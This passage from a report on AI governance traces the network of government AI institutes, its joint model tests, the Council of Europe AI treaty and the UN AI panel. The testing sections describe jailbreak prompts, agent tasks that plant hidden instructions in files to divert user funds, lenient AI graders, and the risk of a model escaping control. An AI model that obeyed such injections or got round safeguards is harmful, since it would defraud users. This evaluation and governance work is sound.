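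American and Chinese support shows the same trade-off more clearly. Both countries signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, neither of which limits what developers may do. Of the two, only the United States joined the Seoul ministerial statement, which included a plan for shared thresholds, and neither signed the Paris Call.

### The next meetings

Voluntary pledges have continued since the Paris Call. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reported on 4 December 2026 that leading developers had agreed to ten principles for responsible AI, the Dumfries House Principles. Negotiations began about two months earlier, after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting in Scotland. Google signed alongside Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, so its absence from the Paris Call does not mean it rejects voluntary pledges in general.

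Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. Britain will chair the G20 that year and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These subjects overlap heavily with the Paris Call, but the G20 includes the United States and China, so Britain would have to persuade them to accept promises they did not make in Paris.

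## The network of government AI institutes, 2024 to 2026

Nine countries and the European Union have linked their public AI institutes in a network that tries to make tests of AI models comparable. The network held its founding meeting 183 days after governments announced the plan, and published its first joint test results on the day of the meeting. It ran two more joint tests by July 2025 and published its first guide to good practice in July 2026. The network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

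| Milestone | Date | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date: statement of intent in Seoul | 21 May 2024 | – |
| Agreed text: joint mission statement | 20 November 2024 | 183 days |
| First output: results of the pilot test | 20 November 2024 | 183 days |
| Legal effect | – | – |

### From two institutes to ten members

Britain and the United States each announced a national AI safety institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. TIME reported that they wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves, and that other countries followed. About 200 days later, in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network". Their statement of intent, published by the UK government, lists possible joint activities, such as sharing information about models, monitoring harms and safety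 incidents, and creating tests.

The network's ten members are Britain, the United States, Canada, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. China is not a member. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members. In September 2024 the American secretaries of state and commerce confirmed that Kenya would be the last member to join for the time being, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

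The founding meeting opened in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as the first chair. In their mission statement, the members called the network a "forum" for technical expertise. They chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

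The next table sets each step against the frontier.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step | ECI record | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes announced | early November 2023 | – | 126.2 | – |
| Statement of intent | 21 May 2024 | about 200 | 128.8 | 2.6 |
| Founding meeting | 20 November 2024 | 183 | 136.6 | 7.8 |
| New name announced | 9 December 2025 | 384 | 153.1 | 16.5 |
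| First guide to good practice | 23 July 2026 | 226 | at least 162.5 | at least 9.4 |

The network formed quickly for an international body, although its first output took roughly twice as long if counted from the first two institutes instead of the Seoul statement. Agreeing on guidance took much longer. The guide came out 610 days after the founding meeting, and the ECI record rose by at least 26 points in that time.

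### The joint tests

| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results published | 20 November 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 |
| Institutes with a recorded role | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Four in the main tests, not named |
| Subject | School maths, reading comprehension, knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; cyberattack tasks | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; cyberattack tasks |
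| Time from test to publication | At most 50 days | Probably at most 82 days | Probably at most 157 days |

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same three public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared their code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different rules to pick out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If governments had agreed on a threshold of 92% for this test, Singapore's first score would have put the model below it, and the other two scores would have put it above.

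The gap was larger on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers. The American team, which spent time improving its instructions and had the model reason step by step, measured 82.7. Singapore got 77.5 and Britain 73.3 with basic instructions. All three scores are valid, but a government that wants to know what a skilled attacker could get out of a model needs the highest one, while a lower one may be closer to what an ordinary user would see.

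The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* that these two benchmarks were probably already too easy to tell good models apart. Its members used them anyway to practise testing together, so the scores don't show how dangerous the model was.

#### Ten languages

Singapore led the multilingual tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Another AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades.

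Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaking. In several languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. The full report on the exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), cautions that most results come from a single run and that few people checked each language.

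*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. Unreliable grading is therefore not confined to languages with little training data.

Britain also ran Mistral Large on two sets of cybersecurity tests, one of them from France. This time the institutes had agreed on the prompts in advance, which shortened the review afterwards, according to *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

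#### Agents

The agent exercise was about models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led the part on fraud and data leaks, for which each of two models attempted 156 tasks in each language with simulated tools. The tasks were of three types:

- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent should ignore it.
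- A user asks for something harmless that could go wrong. In one task the agent has to post a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. It should leave that one out or ask the user.

The larger, closed-weight model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average, and the smaller, open-weight one in 23%. The highest rate for either model in any language was about 57%. The pass rate reached 60–70% for a few combinations of model and risk, compared with a high of about 99% in the earlier chat-based exercise. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, treats this as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots.

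The comparison is weaker than it looks because the models and tasks differed. The pass rate also does not separate unsafe behaviour from incompetence. In tasks of the third type, the testers recorded a failure when an agent could not use its tools, and agents often failed at harmless tasks for technical reasons (about 30% of the time in English). A model that passed 23% of the tasks therefore acted harmfully in only some of the other 77%.

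AI graders had more trouble here too. The two graders the institutes tried disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually too lenient. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. The human reviewers recognised the task as malicious, but the AI graders classed it as harmless.

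In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on 119 tasks and varied the test settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. One model, identified as Model F in the British summary but as Model E by Seah and colleagues, did worse when the testers made its output more random. The models ran into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low.

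### Speed and choice of models

The three institutes tested Llama in October and November 2024, so at most 50 days passed between the start of testing and publication. The network gave no starting dates for the other two exercises. Each drew on lessons from the one before, and if testing began only after the earlier results came out, the same interval was at most 82 days for the second exercise and 157 days for the third. The full report on the multilingual exercise came out about four months after its first results.

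Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set an ECI record, an average of one every 53 days. The pilot fitted within a typical gap between records. The agent exercise may have spanned three such gaps, which is still fairly fast for a joint project of nine institutes in nine languages.

Governments would not have learned much about the frontier from faster publication, however, because the exercises were not designed to measure it. The network named only models that anyone could download. In February 2025 it warned readers not to take the results as evidence that any system was safe or ready for release. Seah and colleagues also put methods ahead of results.

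Some of the same institutes have tested frontier models outside the network. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). They also tested o1 before its release, during a limited period of access (US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). In 2026 the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra on its simulated company networks. Not all of the network's members have access to unreleased models, and developers decide who gets it.

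Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise by October 2026. The latest one therefore dates from three weeks before GPT-5's release, and the ECI record has since risen to 174, 24 points above GPT-5's score. Two members, Korea and Singapore, continued the work by themselves. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data during everyday office tasks, and published the results in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) explain that the idea came from the joint exercise, in which agents had struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them.

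### Who does the testing

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Singapore and Britain led in all three exercises, while Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs in any of them.

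Kenya's role grew from reviewing and analysing the Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the scoring method. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best placed to notice the errors had little control over the grading.

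Low income cannot be the whole explanation, since Canada is rich. The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role, and the reports may omit some of what members did. But a government that joins the network to gain its own testing capacity should not assume that joint exercises will provide it.

### New mandates in Britain and the United States

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to Fortune (2025), the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, but its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security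 from the start.

The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics who saw a turn from safety to national security, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. They had a point about bias, but the government gave the institute a role beyond countering misuse by criminals and hostile states. In a written statement that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, it also pointed to risks from the models themselves and called the institute's work critical to dealing with those risks.

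The United States made a larger change on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that its institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the new centre "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI became industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, according to NIST (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that it would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems.

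Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement by MacKenzie for an American advocacy group, takes the opposite view and welcomes "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both are partly right. CAISI stayed in NIST and kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, which the British institute also covers. But its focus on "demonstrable" risks gives it less reason to study dangers that nobody has yet observed, such as a future model that escapes human control.

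### The network drops "safety"

The United States took no part in the agent exercise published that July, although it remained a member. In December the members met in San Diego. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The official reason, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the science of measurement had to keep pace with AI.

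The trade press immediately noticed that the network had dropped "safety" from its name, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). One reading is that the members retreated from safety. The American and British institutes had already removed the word from their own names, and the network's agenda had narrowed. In Seoul, governments had talked about monitoring incidents, and in San Francisco they had agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including being transparent, comprehensive and reproducible. By early 2026, the members listed as unresolved whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how what the evaluation measures could lead to real harm.

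The other reading is that they settled on work every member could support. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, published by the digital policy project CADE, describes the change as a long-term commitment to rigorous and comparable testing. The network's record also supports this reading. It has compared test methods since its first exercise, long before it changed its name, and Canada and Singapore still use "safety" in the names of their institutes. The United States remained a member, and the 2026 guide builds on a NIST document.

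The second reading better explains the joint work, which hardly changed, but the first is right about the ambitions around it. No published document shows that the United States asked for the new name, though a title without "safety" was clearly easier to reconcile with US policy.

### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out eight points of agreement from San Diego. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. They should match the test's conditions to its purpose, check its quality, report each evaluation separately and state how uncertain the results are. The main findings should make sense to people without technical training, and tests should account for different languages and cultures.

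Few researchers would object to any of this, and it sets no limit on the risk a model may pose. But differences in method can affect results more than differences between models, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Two governments following different rules could draw opposite conclusions from the same test runs.

The members also listed five open questions. By July, individual institutes had published papers on three of them.

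| Open question, February 2026 | Answer by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should evaluations use risk models? | No paper |
| What should evaluators do first when resources are limited? | France: work out which decision the results could change, then start with light tests |
| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: as much as possible, except details that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or jailbreaking |
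| How flexible should report templates be? | No paper |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, rather than models alone? | Singapore: realistic environments, with both the outcome and the steps leading to it under review |

These papers give the views of the institutes that wrote them. The joint guide is narrower and covers how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and log and debug a test. The members completed it around the time of their July meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and wrote it mainly for independent evaluators. It is not binding on developers or institutes.

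Advice of this kind stays useful longer than test scores do, but some of it still becomes outdated. In the agent exercise, a larger token budget made almost no difference, but the British institute warned that this might not hold for stronger models. An evaluator who copied the old limit could underestimate a newer agent.

The members planned to work on further guidance, especially for agents. None seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026, 135 days after the July announcement. That is slightly longer than METR's time horizon takes to double.

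## The Council of Europe treaty on AI, 2019 to 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first international AI treaty that can legally bind states. Governments took 4 years and 8 months to go from the first mandate to an agreed text. More than two and a half years later, in early December 2026, the treaty still bound no state because it had only one of the five ratifications it needs.

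| Milestone | Date | Time since the first mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date: mandate for a preparatory committee | September 2019 | – |
| Agreed text: adoption | 17 May 2024 | 4 years 8 months |
| First output | none by early December 2026 | over 7 years |
| Legal effect | none by early December 2026 | over 7 years |

The states that negotiated the treaty meant to create obligations, unlike the participants in the summits and the network of AI institutes, so the treaty's lack of legal effect is a real delay.

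The treaty has produced nothing yet because its own bodies can't start work until it enters into force. In November 2024 the committee that negotiated the treaty adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights. But HUDERIA is voluntary guidance that governments can use with or without the treaty.

### Two committees

The Committee of Ministers, where the Council of Europe's member governments make decisions, set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019. CAHAI had to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain, but had no mandate to negotiate one. It adopted its final paper on the possible elements of such a framework in December 2021, 27 months after it was set up.

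A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022. Measured from that year rather than 2019, agreeing on a text took a little over two years. According to the explanatory report that accompanies the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the committee's instructions were to write a framework convention that consisted mainly of general principles and was "conducive to innovation".

Eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia and Mexico, joined the negotiations, as did the EU. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. This broad participation gave the treaty a chance of reaching well beyond Europe, but the text had to suit governments with very different views on regulating companies.

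Private companies were the hardest subject in the negotiations. PACE, the Council of Europe's assembly of national parliamentarians, had called for a treaty addressed to "all stakeholders", with mechanisms to ensure compliance. The United States led the states that wanted binding rules mainly for public bodies, while the EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the forum where states negotiated the treaty is essential to understanding how it covers public authorities and companies. The Council of Europe works mainly on human rights, and human rights treaties place their duties on states.

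The other main dispute was over national security. Governments did not want outsiders scrutinizing their intelligence services' use of AI, but a complete exemption would have excluded some of the uses that most threaten privacy and free speech.

These questions stayed open until late in the process. Every provision in the draft of 18 December 2023, which followed the second of three readings, was still subject to reservations, so governments could reopen any of them. The negotiators finished the text in March 2024, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it two months later.

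### What the treaty requires

Each party must ensure that the use of AI systems is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from a system's design to its retirement. The treaty sets out principles for this, including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, along with some more practical duties.

Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to help decide who receives a housing benefit, and the office turns down an applicant. The government must have rules that require the office to document how it uses the system. The applicant should be able to get enough of this information to contest the decision, and must have an effective way to complain to an authority.

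Governments must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems. These include, "where appropriate", testing a system before its first use. Each party must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but it decides this for itself.

Every party must name at least one independent national body to oversee compliance. Within two years of joining, each party must also report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the states in the treaty. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine anyone or inspect an AI system.

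The duties are also loose enough that some states may have to change very little. In most articles, parties promise to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, existing laws can be enough, and the treaty creates no new human rights. A country with strong data protection and anti-discrimination laws might therefore already meet much of the treaty when it ratifies.

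### Companies and exemptions

The dispute over companies ended in a choice, which Article 3 gives to each party. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private firms that act on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs the housing benefit system. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in one of two ways:

- It applies the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies.
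- It takes "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's purpose.

A party announces its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. According to the Dutch government's record, Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies. The EU made the same choice and will implement it through the AI Act, its law on AI. Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining 18 signatories, including the United States and Britain, had made no declaration by October 2026.

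The explanatory report allows these other measures to be voluntary. A government could therefore try to meet its obligation by citing promises like those companies made in Seoul. It would still have to show that the promises addressed the risks, but the binding treaty would then depend on voluntary commitments in the sector that builds frontier models. The drafters expected parties that chose this option to develop their approach over time, though Article 3 does not require them to make it stricter.

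Three kinds of activity are wholly or partly exempt:

| Activity | Exemption | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| National defence | Entirely outside the treaty | Other international law still applies |
| Protection of national security | Parties need not apply the treaty | They must respect international law, including human rights, and their own democratic institutions |
| Research and development on systems not yet available for use | Outside the treaty | Tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law are covered |

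The wording on defence comes from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes the subject from the organisation's work. The exemption for national security was more of a compromise. The treaty covers ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake, so face recognition software could be covered when detectives use it to find a burglar but exempt when an intelligence service uses it to find a spy. The government concerned would usually be the first to decide whether a particular use was a matter of national security.

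### Severe risks from frontier models

The treaty contains almost nothing about the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley Park and Seoul. It does not mention general-purpose models, biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. It sets no capability level at which a developer must stop and gives no government the right to examine a model before release.

A government could still use the treaty against such dangers. A biological attack would threaten the right to life, and parties must manage potential as well as actual effects on human rights. A party could therefore cite the treaty as its reason for requiring developers to test whether their models help people make weapons. But another party could require no such tests and still claim to comply.

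The rules on risk management also fit general-purpose models poorly. Governments must take account of a system's context and intended use, which is straightforward for a program that ranks job applicants but not for a frontier model, which has no single intended use. The provision on moratoriums likewise concerns "certain uses" of AI, not the training of more capable models.

The treaty's research exemption may cover the period in which a developer first learns what a new model can do. The treaty does not define "available for use", so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that only its developer's staff use. OpenAI's safety framework, by contrast, requires safeguards during development for models with critical capabilities.

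The drafters knew about these concerns. The explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiations. But the Council of Europe's mandate is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the report says the treaty is not meant to regulate AI technologies as such. The treaty contains no limits on frontier models, so its slow ratification has not delayed any.

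### How the EU came to ratify first

The EU signed on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature, and ratified it 617 days later.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 5 September 2024 | – |
| European Commission's proposal to ratify | 3 June 2025 | 271 |
| Draft decision by EU governments | 22 July 2025 | 49 |
| European Parliament's consent | 11 March 2026 | 232 |
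| Final decision by EU governments | 21 April 2026 | 41 |
| Ratification | 15 May 2026 | 24 |

The EU needed separate procedures to sign and ratify the treaty. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)264* (2024), dated 26 June 2024, covered only signing. The European Commission (2025) proposed ratification about a year later. National ministers then agreed a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025), but could not adopt it until the European Parliament had consented.

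The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU had signed the treaty eighteen months earlier, and the vote cleared the way for ratification, not signature, as the headline says. Ministers took the last formal step before ratification with the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). The EU then ratified the treaty during a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova.

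More than 80% of the 617 days passed either before the Commission made its second proposal or while the Parliament considered the draft. The EU had adopted the AI Act before it signed the treaty, so it did not spend this time writing new rules for companies. European Interest describes the AI Act and related laws as setting a higher standard than the treaty. The EU took twenty months even though it had most of the necessary law in place and a large majority in favour.

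### Why other signatories are slower

Switzerland needs to write new laws for the treaty. Its government decided on 12 February 2025 to ratify the treaty and signed it six weeks later. It originally planned to have a draft law ready for consultation by the end of 2026. In October 2026 Swiss OFCOM, the federal communications office, said the consultation would take place in spring 2027 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The draft will contain rules on transparency, data protection, discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. After the consultation, the government will have to consider the responses and take a bill through parliament, so Swiss ratification before 2028 seems unlikely.

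States have a good reason for this delay, because changing their laws before they ratify lets them comply from the first day. If they ratify quickly, they may be promising something they cannot yet do.

When a member of the House of Lords asked on 23 June 2026 when Britain would ratify the treaty, the minister gave no date, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She replied that the treaty "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations", and that states have broad discretion in how they carry it out. If so, Britain should find it easier to ratify than Switzerland does, and has less excuse for delay. The questioner pointed out that the government had promised to strengthen existing laws after ratification, which may be part of the difficulty. But if ratification were a high priority, the minister would probably have offered at least a rough timetable.

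Ukraine's parliament must approve the treaty, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025), and the country is at war. The US administration that signed the treaty in September 2024 left office four months later, and its successor refused to sign even the non-binding Paris declaration.

The treaty also seems to attract little attention in national politics. According to MLex's *Regulate AI to protect democracy, Council of Europe tells national parliaments* (2025), Council of Europe officials used a December 2025 conference in the British parliament to raise the treaty's profile and urge national parliaments to take more responsibility for AI. A government gains little at home by ratifying a human rights treaty on AI, and it breaks no obligation under the treaty by waiting, since the treaty is not in force.

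### When the treaty could enter into force

Ten parties signed on the first day, one more by the end of 2024, seven in 2025 and three in 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The latest available copy of the Dutch record, from 23 October 2026, still shows 21 signatories and one ratification. The Dutch database usually adds a signature or ratification within about a month, according to the change log in Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, so the October copy could be missing a very recent one. No further ratification seems to have followed by early December.

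The treaty was almost certainly not in force by then, because to enter into force on 1 December 2026 it would have needed its fifth ratification in August, and the October copy would have included that.

Four more parties must ratify, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The fourth can be any signatory, such as Canada or Japan.

The EU's ratification does not count towards the three that the treaty needs from Council of Europe member states. It covers the territory of 27 of the 46 member states, for matters within the EU's powers, but none of those 27 has signed the treaty separately. The three ratifications will therefore probably have to come from the 15 member states that have signed, all of them outside the EU. Apart from Britain, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine, most of these are small countries. Ratifications count equally whatever the country's size, so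 those of Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino would be enough to meet the requirement.

If the fifth ratification arrived on 15 December 2026, the three-month waiting period would end on 15 March 2027, and the treaty would enter into force on the first day of the following month, 1 April. A ratification later in December would give the same result, while one on 2 January would move it to 1 May. The wait is always between three and four months, slightly less than METR's 131-day doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do.

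If the treaty enters into force in April 2027, it will have taken 31 months from opening for signature. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, which opened for signature in November 2001 and also needed five ratifications, including three from member states, took the same time. The organisation's 1981 data protection convention took more than four years. By these standards the AI treaty is not unusually late, although it will be if most signatories follow the Swiss timetable.

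The delay also limits who can join. Only member states, the EU and the states that took part in the negotiations can sign. Other states, such as India, China or South Korea, would need an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which can issue one only after the treaty enters into force and if every party agrees.

### Frontier models during each phase

| Phase | Dates | Length | Frontier models |
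|---|---|---|---|
| Preparatory committee | September 2019–December 2021 | 27 months | GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 |
| Negotiation | 2022–March 2024 | about 26 months | ChatGPT in November 2022, GPT-4 in March 2023 |
| Adoption | March–17 May 2024 | 2 months | GPT-4o, released four days before adoption |
| Opening for signature | 17 May–5 September 2024 | 111 days | ECI record up from 128.8 to 130.0 |
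| First ratification | 5 September 2024–15 May 2026 | 617 days | ECI record up from 130.0 to 161.7 |
| Wait for more ratifications | 15 May–5 December 2026 | 204 days so far | ECI record up from 161.7 to 174 |

When CAHAI started work, OpenAI's best language model was GPT-2, which could continue a paragraph in fluent English but soon drifted off topic. ChatGPT came out in the first year of the negotiations, so the drafters had more than a year to take account of chatbots, and the final text includes a principle on identifying AI-generated content. The long preparation helped here, because a treaty concluded in 2021 would have come before most of the public debate about such systems.

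The treaty's text has not changed since its adoption in May 2024. Between then and the EU's ratification, the record ECI score rose by 33 points, compared with about 3 points between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. METR estimated GPT-4o's 50% time horizon at 5 minutes. A week before the EU ratified the treaty, it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more, at least a 190-fold increase, though much of that growth came at short horizons, where it was easier.

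These figures are a poor guide to the harm the delay has done, because even a system far from the frontier can violate someone's rights. A crude model from 2019 can unfairly reject a housing application, and may well do so more often than a better model. For a human rights treaty, the number of public offices and companies that use AI matters more than how capable the best model is. Faster progress still adds to the problem indirectly, by making AI useful for more of the decisions the treaty is meant to cover.

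### Whether a technology-neutral text goes out of date

The drafters wrote the treaty to remain applicable as AI changed. In a summary, the Council of Europe says the treaty is "essentially technology-neutral" so that it can "stand the test of time". According to the explanatory report, the drafters covered the whole life of an AI system partly to make the treaty "future proof". They also kept its principles general so that governments could apply them in rapidly changing conditions.

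The treaty's definition of an AI system has held up well so far. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that may influence physical or virtual environments. Both GPT-2 and a 2026 agent that books travel or moves money fit this description. The definition also recognises that systems differ in autonomy, so it still covers more independent agents.

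But the history of the definition shows that general wording can become outdated too. The drafters took it from the OECD, which adopted its first version in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The earlier version referred to predictions, recommendations and decisions, and the OECD added "content" after programs that write text and make images became popular. If the negotiators had finished two years earlier, they might have copied the old wording, although a court could probably have stretched it to include chatbots.

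The duties to individuals are the strongest part of the drafters' case. An applicant who loses a benefit needs an explanation and a way to complain, whatever kind of AI the office used. These duties are as useful in 2026 as when the drafters wrote them, whereas a rule about the particular software of 2022 would be obsolete.

However, the treaty's general rules leave difficult technical decisions to national regulators, who will have to keep revising them. A party must require testing before first use where appropriate, but the treaty does not specify which tests are good enough. The AI institutes' joint exercises showed how much results depend on the method, and how quickly methods have to change when models become agents. The treaty can stay the same for decades only because much of the technical detail is in other rules, which do go out of date.

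The treaty's drafters concentrated on how people and institutions use AI and largely exempted research, which was reasonable when the main worries were biased decisions and surveillance. Developers now look for dangerous capabilities before release, but the treaty's neutral wording does not override the research exemption to set rules for that work. The treaty does encourage parties to exchange information about risks that arise in research, which could help with frontier models if governments used it that way.

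The defence also does not address the complaint about delay, because even a rule that would be equally good in 2024 and 2034 protects nobody until it is in force. Someone treated unfairly by an AI system in 2026 cannot rely on the treaty, and the treaty will not normally apply retroactively to that decision once it enters into force.

An amendment to the treaty takes effect only after every party accepts it, so changes will become harder as more states join. Under the preamble, states can instead add further instruments on specific issues. A supplementary treaty on frontier models could set the limits that this one lacks, but states would have to negotiate and ratify it separately.

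## The UN scientific panel and global dialogue, 2023 to 2026

The United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance about 22 months after the UN set up an advisory body on AI. The panel published its first report ten months after the resolution, and the dialogue first met five days later. Neither body can make rules. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks.

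| Milestone | Date | Time since the advisory body began |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date: advisory body | October 2023 | – |
| Agreed text: resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | about 22 months |
| First output: preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | about 32 months |
| Legal effect | – | – |

Counting from the advisory body's creation includes the year its experts spent working out what to propose. Governments first committed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024. The resolution came 338 days later, and the report came 647 days after the commitment.

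### From an advisory body to a first report

Guterres set up the High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. In its final report in September 2024, the body recommended an international scientific panel and a policy dialogue, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Governments included both in the Compact that same month. The General Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members by 20 February 2026, when Guterres spoke about them in New Delhi (Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026)).

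| Step | Date | Time since the previous step | ECI record | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory body | October 2023 | – | 126.2 | – |
| Advisory body's final report; Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | about 11 months | 136.6 | 10.4 |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | 338 days | 150.0 | 13.4 |
| Appointment of 40 experts | by 20 February 2026 | at most 178 days | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| Preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | at least 131 days | 162.5 | 6.3 |
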